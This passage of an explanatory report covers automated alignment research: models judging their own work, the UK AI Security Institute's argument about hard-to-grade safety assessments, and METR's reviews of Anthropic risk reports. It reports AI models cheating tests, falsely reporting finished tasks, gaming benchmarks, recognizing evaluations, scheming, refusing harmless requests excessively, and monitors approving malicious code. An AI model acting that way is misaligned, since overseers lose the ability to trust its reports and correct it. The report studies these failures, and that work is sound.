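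| Whether a method's code obeyed the rules | Claude Opus 4.8, before training | No |
| Whether improvements held up in new conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge | No |
| Whether agents had cheated | Claude Sonnet 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 confirming | No |

The evidence that the methods raised benchmark scores is therefore fairly independent of Claude, particularly where the benchmarks used fixed scoring rules, but the evidence that the agents obeyed the rules and that their improvements carried over to open-ended conversations depends on Claude much more.

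Code approval is the clearest case of a model judging its own work, because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and approved the code. The monitor checked whether the code used benchmark data, training data from the agent or another frontier model, or larger models to generate data. Another check compared the code with the agent's short paper. These checks are fairly concrete, so they leave less room for a shared blind spot than judging whether an idea is good. But if the agent wrongly treats a dataset as different enough from a benchmark to be allowed, the monitor may well make the same mistake.

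Models can also be more lenient toward their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that in one setting this bias made an AI monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious hidden instruction. The study did not test Anthropic's monitors, and the bias may be weaker when a monitor reads code in a separate session. The finding is still a good reason to use a different model to approve code, or at least to measure how often the same model approves code it should reject.

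The later search for cheating had an advantage over the approval step because its monitors could read the agents' reasoning as well as their code, and the reasoning can reveal intentions that the code does not. But access to the reasoning does not make the monitors independent, and the experiments on shared mistakes suggest that a second Claude model will miss some of what the first one misses.

In the audits, Claude's standard for a safe or honest answer could shape both the agent's method and the judge's grade. The rule against training on Claude's own answers limits this risk, because the target model could not simply learn to sound like Claude. Using a judge from another company, or having people grade a sample of conversations, would better show whether any bias remains.

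People don't need to check every record. If a person examined 100 randomly chosen records that the monitors had passed and found no cheating, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the remaining records involved cheating that a person can recognize. The records are long, and the Arcadia case shows that a quick look is not enough. But reading 100 of them carefully is feasible, though reading all 1,601 may not be.

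Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which Claude had a larger role. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model.

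This is closer than the main experiment to the situation Anthropic cares about, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger successor. But the agent spent those 60 hours optimizing the audit score, so the 65% does not come from an independent test. If the audits used the same setup as the main experiment, Claude models did the research, received the training and graded the outcome. Chen and colleagues add that they measured only ten failures and did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

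### Should people design the tests and leave the search to agents?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People would decide what to measure and make the measure hard to game, and agents would search for methods that score better on it. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labor, with people also refining the methods agents find.

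The economic case for using these agents is good. In August, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150. Agents can also try ideas that an expert would dismiss, and Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for their lack of research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are likely to work. Several directions worked that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent devising them, though they expect ideas to become harder to verify if agents optimize only for results.

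Jan Leike, who also worked on the April experiment, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers can already measure progress in many areas. They can use PGR for weak-to-strong supervision, automated audits for the behavior of commercial models, and simulated attacks for safeguards against misbehaving models. In other areas, he suggests they could write down criteria, let agents optimize for them, and revise the criteria until the agents produce something interesting instead of gaming them.

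The experiments show how much work that revision can involve. In a separate part of the August study, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the combined safety measure, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version reached 22. The researchers had added the check for refusals in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without it, they would have chosen a less useful model and thought they had made more than twice as much progress.

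The researchers also had to guard against models that produced gibberish, which a judge would rate as harmless, and models that behaved well because they recognized the test. A team that forgets one of these checks may get an excellent score with no warning that something is wrong. The researchers knew to look for these problems because they had seen them in ordinary models. New or very rare failures may have no benchmark, and some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive.

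*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) puts the bottleneck even earlier, in turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging whether the question captures the worry. PGR illustrates this difficulty. Calculating it requires correct labels, which the researchers had because people can judge chatbot replies and check mathematics. But the worry behind the experiment is about tasks that people cannot label correctly, and an excellent PGR on today's tasks does not establish whether a method would work on those.

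Agents do not yet seem able to take over the design of evaluations either. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running one of Meta's Muse models to create benchmarks for AI research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on a benchmark the agent made alone, which left almost no room for improvement. When a person gave the agent a one-sentence instruction, the scores on two other benchmarks were 83.1 and 90.7. With detailed instructions and a selection of sources, they fell to 65.9 and 84.4. The benchmarks the agent made alone also failed validity checks more often.

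That study had only one fully unaided run, and each benchmark contained just ten tasks. The same Muse model designed the benchmarks and judged their validity, so a flaw it did not recognize could have passed both steps. The researchers expect agents to get better at this work.

One of the Arcadia projects gives some reason to agree. Its agents had to train a hidden behavior into a model so that later training would not remove it, and they reached the maximum score almost at once. They then built harder tests of their own and used them to develop better methods. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the run. Arcadia calls this the most successful of its three projects by far, and suggests that the agents did better research because they could no longer improve the official score. But people still had to decide whether the new tests measured anything worthwhile, and the agents'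 descriptions of their work had become increasingly hard to understand.

Leike accepts that some research will be hard to handle with this approach. He writes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria, although its work on supervising advanced models focused on them for much of the year. He counts automated alignment research as a whole among those tasks. Anthropic hopes it could eventually use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge such work. Such a method would have to transfer reliably to new tasks and large models, and the one tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

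## The UK AI Security Institute's argument about AI-written safety assessments

Anthropic's agents worked on problems with a score, but no score can settle whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Someone has to weigh all the evidence and make an estimate. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that as AI agents take over more of the work of assessing safety, the agents could help produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

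Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with researchers who fail to align the next AI system but believe they have succeeded. The paper sets aside two other dangers. One is sabotage by a scheming agent, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues its own aim. The other is that researchers find no way to align the next system, in which case they would know they had failed.

### A chain of assessments

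Bowkis and colleagues use "overall safety assessment" to mean an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next system is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a company's risk report or one person's judgement.

The institute examines a plan in which a company builds a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Human researchers and many copies of the current agent study the next one, and the company deploys it if the assessment is good enough. The new agent then helps assess its successor. The plan draws on proposals by Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer but differs from each of them.

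The first agent must not be scheming, and each step in capability must be small enough for the current agent to help with the next. A mistake at one step can undermine the later ones, because a wrongly approved agent then produces evidence about its successors. If each assessment had an independent 98% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row were all sound would be about 82%.

In the early stages, people make most of the difficult judgments. Agents try to improve scores, build tests and monitor other models, while people decide whether a result will hold outside the experiment and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. Later, agents invent the measures and write the assessments, and people act more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders.

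People may hand over some of this judgement without noticing. An agent that looks for bad behavior in a new model has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. Each choice is small, but together they affect what anyone can conclude from the experiment.

### Judgements that are hard to grade

The argument's central premise is that a safety assessment depends on tasks whose answers nobody can reliably grade. Bowkis and colleagues borrow Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, people's judgement is systematically flawed.

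One such task is deciding what a measurement shows about alignment. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can train it, test it on a benchmark and adjust the training. But alignment researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful system.

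Another task is combining many uncertain results into one probability. Bowkis and colleagues also mention steering a whole body of research, which includes deciding whether it covers enough possibilities.

Mistakes on these tasks can survive review without any bad intent. Suppose developers train agents by rewarding research that people approve of. If people's judgement has a consistent flaw, the training also rewards the mistakes that the flaw leads them to approve. Reviewers with the same flaw will then approve those mistakes in the agents' research.

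Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests as evidence that models already present failures as successes. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed the task in 29% of samples. But the developers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their prediction is about harder tasks, and tests with known answers can support it only indirectly.

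### Why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones

Human alignment research also contains undetected mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse when agents do the research.

The argument starts with optimization pressure. Human researchers also want their colleagues' approval, but developers train models on people's approval directly and at great length. This training removes mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. An agent's work could therefore contain fewer errors than a person's and still be more dangerous to rely on after review.

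Agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily spot that file name. But models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the wording of a test might reveal that it is a test in ways no human reviewer would think to check.

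A third reason is that copies of an agent have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training process, so their papers are more likely to be wrong in the same way. This reason has the best empirical support. Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes, although they answered short questions rather than writing research papers.

Agents can produce far more research than people can, which makes these problems harder to manage. The added volume means more mistakes in total and more pressure on reviewers to work quickly. An assessment that cites hundreds of results also has more hidden connections between those results.

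The last reason applies mainly to future systems. A method for aligning a system far more capable than people might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns that an agent has learned from vast amounts of data and cannot turn into an argument people can follow. Reviewers would then have no way to find a mistake in the method.

The paper supports these reasons with examples and citations but reports no experiment comparing undetected errors in human and AI research. Some features of AI research make errors easier to find. Agents leave detailed records, which greatly improved the accuracy of human auditors in the study by Luo and colleagues, and researchers can rerun the same agent or question a copy of it from partway through its work. These advantages help most when someone suspects a problem and knows where to look.

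### Why alignment cannot rely on trial and error

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance, the luminiferous aether, though they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. They were able to correct the mistake because people kept testing and building on ideas in physics, which exposed the wrong ones.

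Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works better in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, than in fields where they are hard to test, such as psychology. It also doesn't guarantee steady progress, since the share of a field's findings that are correct can fall. For alignment, the decisive test may be deployment. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company could discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system, when it may be too late to correct.

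This premise is the most open to challenge, because companies do learn from the models they deploy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the company's experience with earlier models as the basis for one argument that the newest ones are not severely misaligned. Small failures in weaker models can expose a bad method before much depends on it.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers can currently test their methods only on systems weaker than people. These systems often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways, and the methods may not work on a system that does neither. Past experience therefore gives more protection if misalignment develops gradually, with minor incidents first, than if it appears suddenly in a model that has passed every test. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its own assessment.

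### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper it relies on is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the "persona selection model", a theory that explains an AI assistant's behavior by the human-like character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading at once.

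The paper gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. They then read ten papers, each reporting one test that the system passed. A scheming system passes each test half the time and any other system always passes, so each pass halves the odds of scheming. If the tests are independent, ten passes divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves odds of 1 to 4,096, or a chance of about 0.02%.

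Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every system passes every test, so the results are uninformative. The effect is easiest to follow by counting 102,400 imaginary cases.

| | Tests are independent | Tests share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are scheming | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Scheming systems that pass all ten tests | 20 | 2,066 |
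| Other systems, all of which pass | 81,920 | 81,920 |
| Chance that a system that passed is scheming | 0.02% | 2.5% |

In a tenth of the 20,480 scheming cases, or 2,048, the assumption is false and the system passes automatically. In the other 18,432 cases the tests work, and one system in 1,024 passes all ten by luck, which adds 18. The total is 2,066 scheming systems that pass, or 2.5% of the 83,986 systems that pass overall.

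(Simply weighting the two outcomes, 90% of 0.02% plus 10% of 20%, gives 2.0%. That is slightly too low because ten passes in a row are themselves a sign that the tests may not work. They raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 12%.)

A researcher who treats the papers as independent therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 100, although nobody has misreported a result. The ten papers provide little more evidence than three independent ones would. Ten more papers of the same kind would leave the chance of scheming at about 2.4%, but research that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 5% would roughly halve it, to 1.3%.

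The calculation is easy because the example has one shared assumption, which the researcher knows. In practice, agents, human reviewers and research methods can all introduce connections between papers, and some of these will be unknown. Several papers can fail together even when no two of them appear related. The connections can also change. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time.

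Anthropic's report is a real example of an assessment that combines evidence. The third of its eight numbered claims about misalignment is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior widely without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support this one. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely", while two arguments about training processes suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

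Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but less so if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's own list of limitations says that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken both the alignment tests and some of the experience with earlier models at once. The report also contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so a Claude model is already among the reviewers of an assessment of Claude models.

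Having an agent pick the few most important papers would simplify the problem, but the whole assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which engineers can use in safety cases to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These networks help only with the dependencies that somebody has thought to include.

### Generalization from easier tasks

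If people can't correct these errors afterwards, the agents have to judge well the first time. More human feedback won't help them do that if the feedback is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for this work.

One approach is to train an agent on an easier task and rely on generalization, where what it learns carries over to the harder one. For example, researchers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such designs, but researchers can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those results are already known. An agent that predicts them well may have learned what makes models behave honestly.

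The agent may instead have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the tests do not measure honesty, an agent can master them without getting better at the harder task. Researchers would have to grade its work on the harder task to find out, which they could not do in the first place. Anthropic's April experiment gives a reason for caution even where people can grade the answers, because a method that did well on small models produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

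Bowkis and colleagues think researchers could address this problem either by understanding generalization well enough to predict when it will work or by getting better at grading the harder task. They worry less about whether an agent will still perform well when it moves from training to real use, because developers can keep training it on what it encounters there.

### Scalable oversight

The other approach is scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim, and a human judge may need to settle only the one step the argument depends on.

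Bowkis and colleagues identify two obstacles to breaking an assessment into smaller questions. Some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgement. For example, an assessment might depend on how well results from a deliberately misaligned small model apply to a much larger one, and experts may disagree about that. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge each part more reliably than they would judge the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

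The second obstacle is combining the answers. Existing versions of debate treat a claim as a chain of deductions, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, like those of the ten papers, so people could answer every smaller question correctly and still reach the wrong overall estimate. Bowkis and colleagues say no existing method deals with this satisfactorily.

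Developers could take simpler measures, such as choosing and training human judges more carefully or requiring agents to point out the decisions their conclusions depend on. These would help somewhat, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them not to be enough because human judgement has its own limits.

Researchers can already study both approaches on problems with known answers. They can have non-experts use an AI system to grade work that otherwise only experts could grade, then compare the verdicts with the experts'. They can also test agents on research that people finished after the agents' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. This would give their argument a measured rate of undetected errors, which it currently lacks.

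The institute's most unusual proposal is to compress a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would reward an agent for choosing studies from which a second agent could predict the conclusions of the whole collection. People could then check those few results carefully. This would leave fewer connections to keep track of, but an assumption shared by the entire collection could easily carry over into the new studies.

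### Leike, Carlsmith and Clymer

Leike, Carlsmith and Clymer are more hopeful than the Institute about handing alignment research to AI. All three wrote before the Institute's paper appeared, but each challenges a different part of its argument.

Leike disputes how much of the work is hard to supervise. His essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers can measure progress on most of alignment. If so, the judgements that nobody can grade make up less of the work, and the problem increasingly looks solvable. The two sides partly agree, since Bowkis and colleagues cite the same essay on the lack of progress on the hardest tasks. The ten papers also show why even a few ungradable judgements could matter, since one unexamined assumption can outweigh a great deal of well-measured evidence.

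In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith shares much of the Institute's concern and treats the difficulty of evaluating research as a problem separate from scheming. But Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, which experiments can partly check, from conceptual research, which is much harder to evaluate. Automating empirical research first could give people better tools for judging conceptual research. This challenges the pessimism about remedies, since people's ability to check research might improve as the agents do. The approach works only if the empirical research is done in time and the resulting tools do not have the same hidden flaws.

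In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Clymer asks when developers would be justified in leaving safety work to AI agents. The agents would have to be at least as capable as the human experts they replace, and developers would need good reason to trust them to pursue the work as those experts would. This challenges the idea that people must be able to evaluate the research itself. Patients, for example, rely on surgeons without being able to judge each decision. Showing that an agent deserves this trust would also require a safety assessment, but that agent would be near human level, and people can still test such agents fairly well. The Institute's argument applies most strongly to the later steps, when the trusted agents assess successors that people cannot test.

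### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators are a more immediate safeguard, because they may not share a company's assumptions or its interest in a reassuring answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports.

In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. The company relied partly on a survey of its staff, which Bowkis and colleagues mention as an informal way of making an overall assessment. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

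METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had shown that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any of them. Some of this evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model. With a more dangerous system, learning by trial and error in this way may come too late.

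The November reviews concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

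The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model developer crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic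 said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR could make this correction because it had unusual access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that lists data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

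Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. One public basis for this estimate is a composite of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

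Readers cannot check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

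Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could itself be dangerous. But the redactions make the public rely partly on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, and METR acknowledges that this requires more trust in it than would be ideal. METR took no payment and was free to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered. But it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data, and noted that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

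Outside review also takes time. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models on November 5, nearly four months later. In that time, a company progressing twice as fast as before can get as far as it used to in almost eight months, and it may already be using a newer model to help build the next one.

METR found a miscounted answer, a thin survey and a summary that sounded more certain than the private version. Careful people could find ordinary errors like these by reading the documents and asking questions. An assumption that Anthropic, its models and METR all shared would be much harder to detect.

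The August report's case that Anthropic's models are not dangerously misaligned, which is the part closest to the Institute's argument, received a much lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews, following Anthropic's announcement of greater access for independent evaluators.
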